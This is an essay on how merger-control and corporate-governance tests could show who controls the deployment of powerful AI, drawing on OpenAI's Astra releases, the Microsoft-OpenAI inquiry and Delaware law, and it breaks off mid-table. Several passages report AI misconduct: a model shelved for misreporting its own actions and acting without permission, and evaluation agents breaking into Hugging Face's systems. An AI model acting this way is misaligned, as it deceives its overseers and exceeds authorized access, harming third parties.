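# Who controls the deployment of powerful AI: tests of control and market dominance, and their limits

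## What a developer decides, and when its power over others is too great

Control over the deployment of artificial intelligence (AI) is the power to decide whether an AI model goes into use, who may use it, on what terms, and when that use ends. At present this power lies mostly with the developers that train the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A developer holds its model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. The developer therefore makes the first decision about deployment, though a government may ban some uses and a customer may go elsewhere.

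A developer's decisions about deployment matter more as its models become more capable. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change the economy or the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. If one company controlled such a system, its choices about release and price would affect people who never bought anything from it. Courts and authorities have developed tests for who controls a company and whether a company dominates a market, for use in mergers, monopoly cases and shareholder disputes. The same tests might show whether one AI developer holds too much power over deployment, but using them this way is a proposal. No competition authority or court is known to have applied a test of "unacceptable leverage" to an AI developer, and the phrase has no settled meaning in law.

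### The deployment decisions

A deployment decision is a choice to release, restrict, price, modify, use internally or withdraw a model. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made most of these choices in September 2026, the example used here. They concerned GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in stages from September 3, and GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned successor that it shelved.

A developer decides whether and when to release a model. In *Path to Astra*, a post of September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.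 OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, strengthened the safeguards, concluded that they sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and went ahead. OpenAI both set the threshold and judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

By contrast, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to bring to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in October. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on September 28, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model had shown more deception than its predecessor, at times misreporting what it had or had not done, and had pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI again set the standard itself, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope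 and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Customers waited nearly two months for a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

A developer that does release a model must then decide who can use it. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced that a limited set of organizations would have the model on the first day. Paying ChatGPT users would follow "over the coming days", along with customers of the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity features for a small group of testers. Defenders in an access programme named Daybreak Blue would get them next, while the version for everybody else refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. The slow start was partly for safety, but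 a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it would also give OpenAI time to add computing capacity, because Astra is "a very large model". According to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, some users resented the wait, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized. Anthropic had earlier restricted the release of its model Mythos, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the two launches.

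A developer also sets the price and terms of access. OpenAI's page for business customers, *GPT‑6 Astra*, lists a starting price of $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output (tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). In November, the company cut both prices by 20% for GPT-6.2 Astra, to $8 and $40, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*. Terms can matter as much as price. Some API customers may ask OpenAI to retain none of their data, but OpenAI has to approve the request.

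A developer uses safeguards to decide what the model will do for the people who have access to it. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives accounts it considers higher-risk a version of the model that refuses a wider range of requests. A monitoring system also checks Astra's reasoning and actions and can halt a task. OpenAI warned customers that the system would sometimes halt legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no evident link to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but for customers using the API, the task stops.

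Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not it later releases the model. OpenAI's staff had Astra weeks before the public did, and OpenAI says its engineers used it to find a memory problem that was slowing Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published at launch, the company encrypted stored copies of the model, required each Astra model to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, and restricted access at first. Internal deployment can itself be a source of power, but outsiders see little of it.

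Withdrawing a model ends access that people already have. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was a refusal to release, since the public never had the model. The closest OpenAI came to a withdrawal in these events was pausing internal Astra workloads that did not meet the new safeguards until they complied. Withdrawing a model from customers would usually do more harm than never releasing it, because customers will have built products and habits around it.

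### Leverage

Leverage is the ability to change what others can do by making, or threatening to make, a deployment decision. For example, a company that protects hospital networks could use Astra's full cybersecurity features to find flaws before attackers do, but must rely on older tools if it lacks access. OpenAI can change this company's prospects by adding it to the group of testers or leaving it out.

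How much leverage that gives OpenAI depends on what alternatives exist and who controls them. OpenAI also sells a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, which came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on one coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost, according to company tests reported by ASCII.jp. A programmer who lost access to Astra would therefore have a close substitute, but OpenAI could withdraw that too. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 5.5 points below Astra on a benchmark of professional work, so it may be a weaker substitute, but it limits OpenAI's leverage more because OpenAI doesn't control it.

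A test of leverage has to begin with what a developer could do, and treat what it has done as one piece of evidence. OpenAI openly used its leverage over security firms when it restricted Astra, and its reasons may well have been good. A developer that has never cut anybody off may have just as much leverage. Its customers may defer to its wishes without hearing a threat, because they know what they would lose by refusing. Good motives do not remove a developer's leverage, and motives can change with the management.

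Power over a developer is also distinct from the developer's power over others. Investors, directors, suppliers of computing capacity and governments may be able to make OpenAI release a model or hold it back, while OpenAI may be able to make customers, rivals and whole industries change their plans. Neither kind of power implies the other. An investor who owned every share in a developer would control it completely, but would gain no leverage over others if nobody needed its models. Most hospitals could depend on a model from a developer that has thousands of small shareholders and no controlling owner. Some organizations both have power over a developer and are subject to its power. Semafor reports that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on the day Astra launched. A buyer of that size can put pressure on a developer by refusing its product, but may later need that product.

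The definition excludes accidents. Before Astra's release, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such damage is relevant to whether a developer is safe, but it is not leverage, because the agents' unauthorized actions caused it, not a deployment decision.

### Merger review, competition law and corporate governance

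In merger review, an authority examines a deal that joins companies or gives one of them influence over another, to stop deals that would leave customers with too little choice. In most large cases the authority acts before the companies combine, because it is hard to separate them afterwards. The review concerns the change a deal brings about, so it does not apply when a company becomes powerful by building a better product.

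Merger review is part of competition law, which is called antitrust law in the United States. Competition law also forbids rivals to fix prices or divide up customers, and it restricts the ways a powerful firm may keep its position, such as denying competitors something they need. Size alone is generally not an offence. In the European Union, a firm may lawfully be dominant but may not abuse its dominance. A firm is dominant if its market power lets it act largely independently of competitors, customers and consumers.

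Corporate governance covers the rules on who directs a company and for whose benefit. The main worry is that the people in charge will serve themselves at the company's expense. For example, a shareholder with enough votes to choose the board might have the company buy assets from another of his businesses at an inflated price. The law protects the company and its other investors from him, but customers and bystanders usually have to look elsewhere for protection.

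A legal test in any of these fields has four parts. The trigger is the event that allows an authority or court to act. The threshold is what it has to find. Evidence covers the facts that count towards the finding, and who must prove them. The consequence is what the authority or court may then order. In simplified form:

| Field | Trigger | Threshold | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
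| Merger review | A deal that gives one company influence over another | The deal would substantially reduce competition | Votes, board seats, contracts, market shares | A ban, or approval on conditions |
| Competition law on powerful firms | Conduct such as refusing to supply a rival | The firm has great market power and its conduct harms competition | Customers' ability to switch, prices, internal documents | A fine, an order to stop, a duty to give access |
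| Corporate governance | A shareholder's lawsuit | Directors or a controlling shareholder breached their duties | Board minutes, voting power, private interests | Damages, or reversal of the transaction |

A test can fail at any one of its parts. OpenAI acquired no company when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so the decision did not trigger merger review, however much it mattered. Even when two companies have a relationship to examine, the case may stop early. In 2025, the UK's competition authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for review.

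Another problem is that much of what outsiders know about a model comes from its developer. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would go after targets outside its task. On September 1, OpenAI reported a failure rate of 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days later, it reported 48% on the launch page, for a test it described in similar terms. The two percentages may come from different versions of the test. Astra's failure rate was zero on both pages. On September 9, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. An authority that wanted to rely on either percentage would need the underlying data and people able to interpret it.

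### The argument in four premises

The case for borrowing these tests rests on four premises:

1. Tests of control can identify who decides.
2. Tests of dominance and dependence can show how far others constrain the decision.
3. The harms that these tests guard against are the ones that matter for powerful AI.
4. A finding leads to a remedy that improves matters.

If all four premises hold, existing law offers a workable way to recognize and address excessive power over deployment. The first two are factual claims about what the tests can detect. With GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, Jain explained the decision to the press, but that does not establish whether the safety team, the chief executive or the board made the final decision. The second premise requires some way to measure how much OpenAI stood to lose from the delay, with Anthropic competing for the same business customers.

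Unlike the other premises, the third concerns what people have reason to care about. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra cost a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra and did better on professional work, which competition law would count as good for customers. ASCII.jp reports that it was also the first publicly released model that OpenAI rated "High" for the ability to speed up AI research, including work on its own successors. A person worried about transformative AI may care far more about that rating than about the lower price. An authority could measure prices and market shares perfectly without addressing that person's concern.

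The difficulty with the fourth premise is that a remedy can also make things worse. When a dominant firm withholds something its rivals need, one possible remedy is to order the firm to supply it. Ordering OpenAI to supply Astra's strongest cybersecurity features would reduce its leverage over security firms, but it would also spread a tool that can break into well-protected systems. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on who receives access and how well they guard it.

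### Unacceptable compared with what?

Calling a developer's power unacceptable implies that some other arrangement would be better, so the judgment can depend on which alternative one has in mind. One alternative is several private developers of similar strength. Each would have less leverage, because customers turned away by one could go to another. But if one company held back a model for safety reasons, a competitor with lower standards might release a similar one. OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, for example, did not restrict other developers' models.

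A state could make these decisions instead. Voters in a democracy can remove their government, while most people affected by OpenAI's choices have no vote in the company. But a state already commands police and armed forces, and control of transformative AI would add to these powers, which no company has. Someone who fears an overly powerful government more than an overly powerful company may accept more private leverage than others would.

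The remaining option is not to deploy the model, or not to deploy it yet. This removes the developer's leverage over customers, although the developer may still use the model internally. It also deprives people outside the company of the model's benefits. A hospital whose software contains a flaw that Astra could have found is worse off without Astra, unless an attacker would have used Astra to find the flaw first.

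In merger review, the authority asks how much competition there would be without the deal, so its usual point of reference is a market with several private firms. This comparison leaves out rule by a state and a decision not to deploy, so anyone who uses the test for powerful AI has to add those alternatives separately.

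## Control of one company by another: the tests in merger review

Before an authority compares a market with and without a deal, it has to decide whether merger law covers the deal. In the UK and the European Union, that depends largely on control, meaning how much power one company has gained over another's decisions. Authorities have applied their tests of control to several AI companies, most thoroughly to OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft.

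### Influence and control

UK merger law, enforced by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), recognizes three levels of control, all concerning a company's "policy". The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the decision that ended its inquiry into the two companies, defines policy as a company's behaviour in the marketplace, including its strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve commercial objectives. This definition covers a developer's choices about release, price and access. It fits internal deployment less well, because a model that stays inside the company may not affect the company's behaviour in any market for months.

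Material influence is the ability to materially affect a company's policy without determining it. De facto control is the ability to determine policy without majority ownership, and a controlling interest is a majority of the votes. Suppose a cloud company owns 20% of an AI developer and has a seat on its board. It has material influence if the other directors usually listen to it about which products to release but sometimes overrule it. It has de facto control if the other shareholders are so scattered that its votes always decide the outcome. With 51% of the votes, it would have a controlling interest. According to the law firm Willkie, a holding of 25% or more generally gives material influence, and a smaller one can do so when combined with, for example, a board seat. An investor that moves up a level, such as from material influence to de facto control, can trigger a new review.

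The EU standard is decisive influence over a company's strategic decisions, which Willkie describes as a higher threshold than material influence. EU law also counts the power to block strategic decisions, such as the budget or the appointment of senior managers, so a shareholder with such a veto may have decisive influence even if it cannot impose its own plans. The CMA gives the use of veto rights as an example of material influence, so the British and European tests do not match exactly.

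In the United States, the Clayton Act forbids a company to acquire shares or assets if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially or to tend to create a monopoly. The government does not have to show that the buyer would control the target. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the authorities before they complete deals above certain values, but exempts small shareholdings bought solely for investment. A deal that is not notified can still break the Clayton Act, but the authorities have to discover it themselves. The National Law Review's *Competition Currents* (2026) reports that a court struck down a new notification form and that the agencies have asked for comments on the thresholds and the investment exemption, with a decision on next steps expected by the end of 2026.

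| Standard | Law | What brings a deal within it |
|---|---|---|
| Material influence | UK | The buyer can affect policy materially |
| De facto control | UK | The buyer can determine policy without majority ownership |
| Controlling interest | UK | The buyer has outright voting control |
| Decisive influence | EU | The buyer can decide or block strategic decisions |
| Clayton Act | US | The buyer acquires shares or assets, with no minimum level of control |

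Control alone is rarely enough to allow a review. Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime* explains that in the UK a deal must also pass a test based on turnover, share of supply, or a hybrid of the two. To pass the share of supply test, the companies must overlap in something they supply or buy and have a combined share of at least 25%. The EU thresholds depend on the turnover of at least two of the companies, so even a very large buyer cannot meet them alone. Turnover is a poor guide to the importance of an AI company, which may spend years on research before it sells much.

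### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI: $1 billion in July 2019, $10 billion in January 2023, and further sums in 2021 and 2024. It also became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing capacity and obtained a licence to its technology. During the inquiry, Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019.

The CMA could no longer act on that influence, because UK law gives it four months from the completion of a merger, or from notice of the material facts if that comes later. In 2019 the CMA had not thought the investment worth investigating, because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK. When Microsoft sent it a briefing note about new agreements in February 2023, the CMA again decided not to investigate, because it thought Microsoft's influence had not changed. The partnership could therefore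 come within merger law only if the CMA found that Microsoft's influence had since increased to de facto control.

The events of November 2023 gave the CMA a reason to look for a change in Microsoft's control over OpenAI. On November 17, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft was told less than an hour before the public announcement. Two days later, Microsoft said it had hired Altman to run a new research lab. On November 20, a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The next morning, Microsoft confirmed that it would hire anyone who wanted to come. That evening, OpenAI announced that Altman would return and most of the board would be replaced.

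The CMA opened its inquiry on December 8 because it saw a reasonable chance that Microsoft had increased its control over OpenAI. After examining both companies' internal documents, it concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of Altman's dismissal and return as OpenAI's chief executive. The dismissal had nothing to do with Microsoft. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff also put pressure on the board. Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors. It gave its views on the new board through Altman, and its role in choosing it was not decisive.

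This account shows a weakness in using merger law to find out who decides. OpenAI's staff, by threatening to resign, mattered about as much to the outcome as its largest investor. Employees could use the same threat to stop or force a release, but merger law does not cover this power because they acquire nothing.

#### Investment and governance

Microsoft's formal rights over OpenAI were modest, and its votes covered little beyond the usual protections for a financial investor. It could not appoint a director, though the agreements of 2019 and 2021 had allowed it to appoint one to the non-profit's board, which it never did. After Altman's return, it acquired the right to send a non-voting observer to that board, a right it gave up in July 2024.

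The internal documents showed that Microsoft had more power than the contracts suggested. According to the CMA, Microsoft was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. But OpenAI had since found other sources of money, and a developer that has other funders can more easily refuse a demand from its largest one. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, as well as Microsoft. It also arranged to borrow up to $4.4 billion from a group of banks.

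#### Computing capacity

Microsoft had a stronger hold over OpenAI through compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run models. Without enough compute, a developer cannot release a model widely, even if its board wants to. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier for years, while OpenAI's demand grew rapidly. The CMA found that Microsoft could use this position to put significant pressure on OpenAI. It also found that Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some businesses that used other companies' clouds, which is direct evidence of influence over deployment.

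On January 21, 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced new terms. It gave up exclusivity over new capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business first. Microsoft also let OpenAI build capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. This allowed the Stargate Project, a data-centre venture with a planned initial investment of $100 billion.

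Microsoft remained OpenAI's only supplier for API workloads, the computing that serves other companies' software. The new terms therefore reduced Microsoft's influence over how OpenAI trained models more than its influence over how OpenAI sold access to them. The CMA still found that Microsoft could use compute to exert a high degree of influence over OpenAI.

#### Intellectual property

Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with exceptions for OpenAI's own rights and for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The companies also shared revenue from the technology, and their contracts had consent provisions that could give Microsoft a say over OpenAI's business.

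The CMA looked at what happened when OpenAI wanted to work with Microsoft's competitors. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about collaborating with a company whose software competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company apparently built its own product using OpenAI's API. In the same period, Apple approached OpenAI about adding ChatGPT features to its devices. That deal went ahead, and Microsoft seems to have been content with it. The published decision omits much of the evidence as commercially confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how close Microsoft came to having a veto.

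The companies' own accounts of control were unreliable. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. In September 2024, it described potential levers that Microsoft held over five critical inputs and gave examples of their use. By then OpenAI was considering a restructuring, and it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use the restructuring to increase its influence. A company's description of who controls it can change with its interests, so the CMA's power to demand internal documents is very important.

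#### Influencing policy and determining it

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its commercial policy. OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. It had found new investors and sources of compute against Microsoft's interests. Microsoft also pointed to ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI launched in August 2023 and which competed for Microsoft's business customers.

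The CMA acknowledged that there is no "bright line" between influencing policy and determining it. If OpenAI had dropped a plan because it expected Microsoft to object, the decision would have looked like OpenAI's own. Examples of independence are easier to interpret, because an investor probably doesn't control a company that repeatedly does things the investor dislikes.

The January 2025 contract changes weighed heavily in the result. The CMA was deciding whether Microsoft "currently" controlled OpenAI, and it did not say whether it would have found de facto control under the earlier terms. The inquiry lasted 15 months, from December 8, 2023 to March 5, 2025, and the CMA published the full decision on April 15. The companies changed their relationship during the inquiry and again in October 2025, when a restructuring left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI and without the right of first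 refusal (Vaithyanathan 2026, *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*).

The CMA decided that it had no jurisdiction over Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, so it made no finding on competition, although some commentators write that it cleared the partnership. It had worried about foreclosure, in which a company denies its rivals something they need to compete. For example, Microsoft might have restricted rival cloud companies' and software makers' access to OpenAI's models. The CMA never had to determine whether Microsoft could do this or would gain from it, and it stated that its decision was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

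### Partnerships and hiring deals

Vaithyanathan, a policy analyst, counts eight AI transactions that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023, nearly all of which fell outside merger law. The CMA found no qualifying merger in Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, a French developer, or in Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. Germany's Federal Cartel Office concluded that Microsoft's cooperation with OpenAI was not subject to merger control there.

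The CMA has identified commitments to use a partner's compute, agreements to distribute models and the prospect of future collaboration as possible sources of a partner's influence over a developer. Any of these could bring a deal within merger law if it made the developer dependent enough for the partner to influence its policy. A large cloud contract would not be enough if the developer could easily move its work elsewhere.

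The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied these partnerships outside merger review. In early 2024 it ordered five companies to provide information about their AI investments and partnerships, and its staff published a report in January 2025. Such a study lets an agency examine contracts without first showing that one company controls another or that there is a merger, but it does not lead directly to an order against anyone.

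Hiring deals are harder to classify, because a buyer can obtain a company's ability to build models without buying the company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all the employees of the chatbot developer Inflection, including its chief executive, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. According to *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a review of recent cases by the law firm Mayer Brown, the CMA applied merger rules to the arrangement and cleared it, while the European Commission took no decision because of technical rules on jurisdiction. Vaithyanathan reports that Brazil's competition authority ordered a review, even though the deal was below its revenue thresholds, because in substance it resembled an ordinary acquisition.

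Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff came within UK merger law, while its investment of more than $13 billion in OpenAI did not. After the Inflection deal, Microsoft directed the people who had built Inflection's models, whereas OpenAI's researchers still worked for OpenAI. If those researchers had moved to Microsoft in November 2023, as they had threatened to, the CMA might well have treated that as a merger too.

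A hiring deal can cost more than buying a whole company. In December 2025, Nvidia disclosed that it would pay $17 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a chip start-up, and to hire some of its employees (Dubin, 2026, *How Groq-Nvidia Suit Tests Venture Capital Exit Math*). Companies argue that they don't need to notify regulators of such deals in advance, because no voting shares or productive assets change hands. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said in January 2026 that his agency was examining whether companies had to report these deals or had structured them to avoid doing so. The US Department of Justice has also looked at the Groq deal (Mint, *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*).

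### Nvidia, Run:ai and Hugging Face

Most AI models run on graphics processors, and Nvidia supplies more than half of those used in data centres. In April 2024 it announced that it would buy Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software allocates these chips among computing tasks. TechRepublic's *EU Investigates NVIDIA Deal With Run:ai* puts the price at $700 million. Nobody disputed that Nvidia would gain control, since this was a straightforward purchase. But the deal missed the EU turnover thresholds because Run:ai's revenues were negligible, according to a European Commission explanation reproduced in EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*.

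The deal was also below Italy's thresholds, but the Italian authority can "call in" smaller deals for review if they may pose concrete risks to competition. It called in this one, then asked the Commission to take over the case under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which allows national authorities to refer deals. The Commission agreed on October 31, 2024, saying that the deal threatened to affect competition significantly in markets that probably covered at least the whole European Economic Area. In December it found no competition concerns and approved the purchase.

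Nvidia challenged the referral in court anyway. In September 2024, in a case brought by the biotechnology company Illumina, the EU's highest court had ruled that the Commission could not accept referrals from countries that lacked the power to review the deal themselves. Italy had that power, but Nvidia argues that it was too loosely defined and discretionary to justify a referral, and that Italy made its request too late, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-15/25* (2025). The EU's General Court held a two-day hearing in March 2026, which MLex's *Nvidia fighting EU Commission review of Run:ai deal at court this week* (2026) covered. Nvidia will keep Run:ai whatever the result, but a ruling in its favour could further limit the Commission's power over small deals, as Foo reported for Reuters.

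That power could matter for Nvidia's much larger purchase of Hugging Face, which Nvidia confirmed on September 3, 2026, that it had agreed to make for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face hosts more than three million open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and has 18 million developer users, according to The Indian Express's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). The EU thresholds depend on turnover, not price, so if Hugging Face's European sales are too small, the Commission will need a referral of the kind that Nvidia is challenging to review the deal.

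Nvidia would control Hugging Face, a route by which models reach users, but not the developers that publish models there. This would give it leverage because it could, for example, favour some models in search results or make the platform work best with its own chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that Hugging Face will continue to support models from every developer and that users will not need Nvidia's chips. Some commentators replied that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make models run fastest on its own hardware.

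The US Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The questions are not evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to a lawsuit. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so the authorities can examine its effects before Nvidia takes control. The CMA's review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI ended before it examined the partnership's effects.

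### Deals that stay below the threshold

Vaithyanathan argues that minority stakes, exclusive licences and compute contracts can give a company much of what it would gain from an acquisition without triggering a review. Vaithyanathan adds that advisory firms increasingly present deal structure as a main tool for managing the risk of merger control. If companies design deals around a known threshold, authorities will keep finding deals just below it.

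The outcomes so far do not prove that this is happening. Authorities would also have found that most partnerships fell outside merger law if investors really had limited power over their partners. Microsoft's conduct fits either explanation. It gave up its board observer and its exclusivity over new compute during the inquiry, and the CMA counted both changes in its favour. But the CMA linked the new compute terms to OpenAI's demand for capacity, and OpenAI had its own reasons to want a second supplier. The basic structure of the partnership dates from 2019, before OpenAI had anything to sell in the UK.

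Microsoft was able to affect OpenAI's deployment decisions without reaching the threshold of de facto control, whatever the companies intended. Its hold over compute had already affected what OpenAI could sell and to whom. That evidence shows more clearly than the formal result whether OpenAI alone decides how its models reach the public.

Widening the test could catch ordinary investment, because almost any large investor, lender or supplier has some influence over a company. If financial dependence alone counted as control, Thrive Capital and OpenAI's banks might have needed approval too, and OpenAI would have found it harder to raise the money that made it less dependent on Microsoft. Vaithyanathan accepts that this would be a real drawback and that regulators would need new ways to separate accumulated influence from ordinary investment.

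The CMA currently treats a loan as a source of influence only if the lender's rights go beyond what it needs to protect its money. A wider test could apply the same principle, counting a right to approve product launches but not a right to repayment.

A wider definition of control would not have helped in Microsoft's case, because material influence is already enough to bring a deal within UK merger law, and Microsoft had it over OpenAI from 2019. OpenAI was then too small in the UK to seem worth investigating, and the deal might have failed the turnover and share of supply tests. By the time OpenAI had grown enough to attract scrutiny, the deadline for investigating had passed. Parliament could let the CMA reopen an old investment once a developer reaches a certain size, but investors would then face years of uncertainty about whether they could keep their stakes.

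The UK government has instead proposed making the test more predictable, with a closed list of factors for material influence and de facto control. According to Mondaq's *UK Antitrust Regime Set For Further Reform As Government Pushes Growth Agenda*, the list includes shareholdings (for example, of at least 15%), smaller holdings combined with other factors, board rights, vetoes over strategic decisions, access to confidential strategic information, and commercial or financial arrangements. The CMA supports the proposal and says in *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* that the list needs no additions. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb would go further. Its *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation* says that the present test creates significant uncertainty and recommends a minimum size for the acquisition.

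The government's list would probably still cover everything that mattered in the Microsoft inquiry, since compute contracts and licences are commercial arrangements. A fixed minimum shareholding could exclude a supplier that owns few shares but provides nearly all of a developer's compute. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, included a Competition Reform Bill, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* (2026).

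### Growth without a deal

A merger authority can act only where there is a deal, and changing the definition of control would not alter that. A developer could pay for its data centres out of revenue, hire researchers one at a time and use its own models to speed up its work. Hospitals, banks and government departments could come to rely on it because its products are better. Its leverage might then grow every year without a deal for the authority to review.

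Merger law also does not cover a developer's own decisions just because other companies have made a deal. After SpaceX bought the parent company of Cursor, a coding tool, for $60 billion, OpenAI announced that its models would no longer be available on Cursor from November 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI said it could not be sure SpaceX would respect its contract. An authority could use merger law to examine what SpaceX gained by buying Cursor. But OpenAI, which was not a party to the purchase, made the decision that would deprive Cursor's users of its models.

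## Control inside the developer: the tests in corporate governance

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and investors could press for Sam Altman's return, but only the non-profit's board had the power under company law to reinstate him. Company law also has tests for who controls a board, which can help identify who inside a developer may order, delay or stop a release.

### Routes to control

In a typical American company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders rarely vote on business decisions, so an investor who wants a developer to hold back a model has to persuade the directors or replace them.

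The surest way to control a company is to hold a majority of the votes. A person can also control it through a right to appoint most of its directors, which the charter or a contract may grant to someone with very few shares. As in UK merger law, a shareholder with fewer than half the votes may still have effective control, for example because he is the chief executive.

Courts look for a controller mainly when there is a conflict of interest, such as when a controlling shareholder sells his own assets to the company. A Delaware court may then require proof that the price and the negotiations were fair to the company. According to an article on Mondaq, this "entire fairness" standard is reputed to be the most onerous in Delaware law. A decision to release a model seldom involves such a conflict, so courts usually leave it to the directors under the business judgment rule, which protects decisions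 they make in good faith, on adequate information and without a personal stake.

### Delaware's definition of a controlling stockholder

OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies are both Delaware corporations. Taft's *Delaware Revamps Corporate Law With Senate Bill 21* explains that, until 2025, Delaware had no fixed minimum voting stake for control by a minority shareholder. Judges looked at the facts of each case. In January 2024, a Delaware judge found that Elon Musk controlled Tesla for the purposes of his pay package, although he had only about 22% of the votes. She relied partly on his role as chief executive and his ties to the directors. The state's Supreme Court later restored the package because it disagreed with her remedy of cancelling it.

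Senate Bill 21, which became law in March 2025, introduced a definition. A controlling stockholder is now a person who, together with affiliates and associates, meets at least one of these conditions:

1. The person owns or controls a majority of the votes in elections for directors generally, or for the directors who have most of the votes on the board.
2. The person has the right, by contract or otherwise, to choose a majority of the board.
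3. The person owns or controls at least one-third of the votes, has power equivalent to a majority holder's as a result, and can exercise managerial authority over the company.

A minority shareholder without appointment rights therefore needs a one-third holding to count as controlling, but that holding is not enough by itself. Musk's 22% of Tesla would be below the threshold on its own. According to Willkie (2025), smaller holders can count together as a "control group" if they have an agreement or understanding that gives them joint control.

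Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder, challenged the statute in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. Perla, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* that the court unanimously upheld the statute on February 27, 2026, including its application to earlier events. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the court had to decide whether the statute took away the powers of Delaware's Court of Chancery and whether it unlawfully removed claims that people already had. The court answered no to both. It did not have to decide how much managerial authority a one-third holder needs.

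Lawyers still disagree about how far the definition reaches. Some professors argue that it applies only to the statute's new safe harbours, the procedures that protect a controller's deals from full review. On their reading, judges may still find that a shareholder below one-third is a controller in other cases. A contributor to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025) called this claim "jaw-dropping". Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) describes a later Chancery ruling on another part of the statute, a presumption that certain directors of listed companies are disinterested. Vice Chancellor Lori Will read the presumption broadly and thought legislators had meant to make it stronger than an earlier standard. Shareholders will probably find it harder to show that a director is too close to the person who controls the company.

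### Votes and voting power

A shareholder's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose three shareholders, A, B and C, hold 49%, 48% and 3% of the votes in a developer, and a proposal needs more than half of the votes to pass. Any two of them can pass it. The Banzhaf index measures a shareholder's voting power by counting the winning combinations that would lose without that shareholder.

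| Holders in favour | Combined votes | Critical holders |
|---|---|---|
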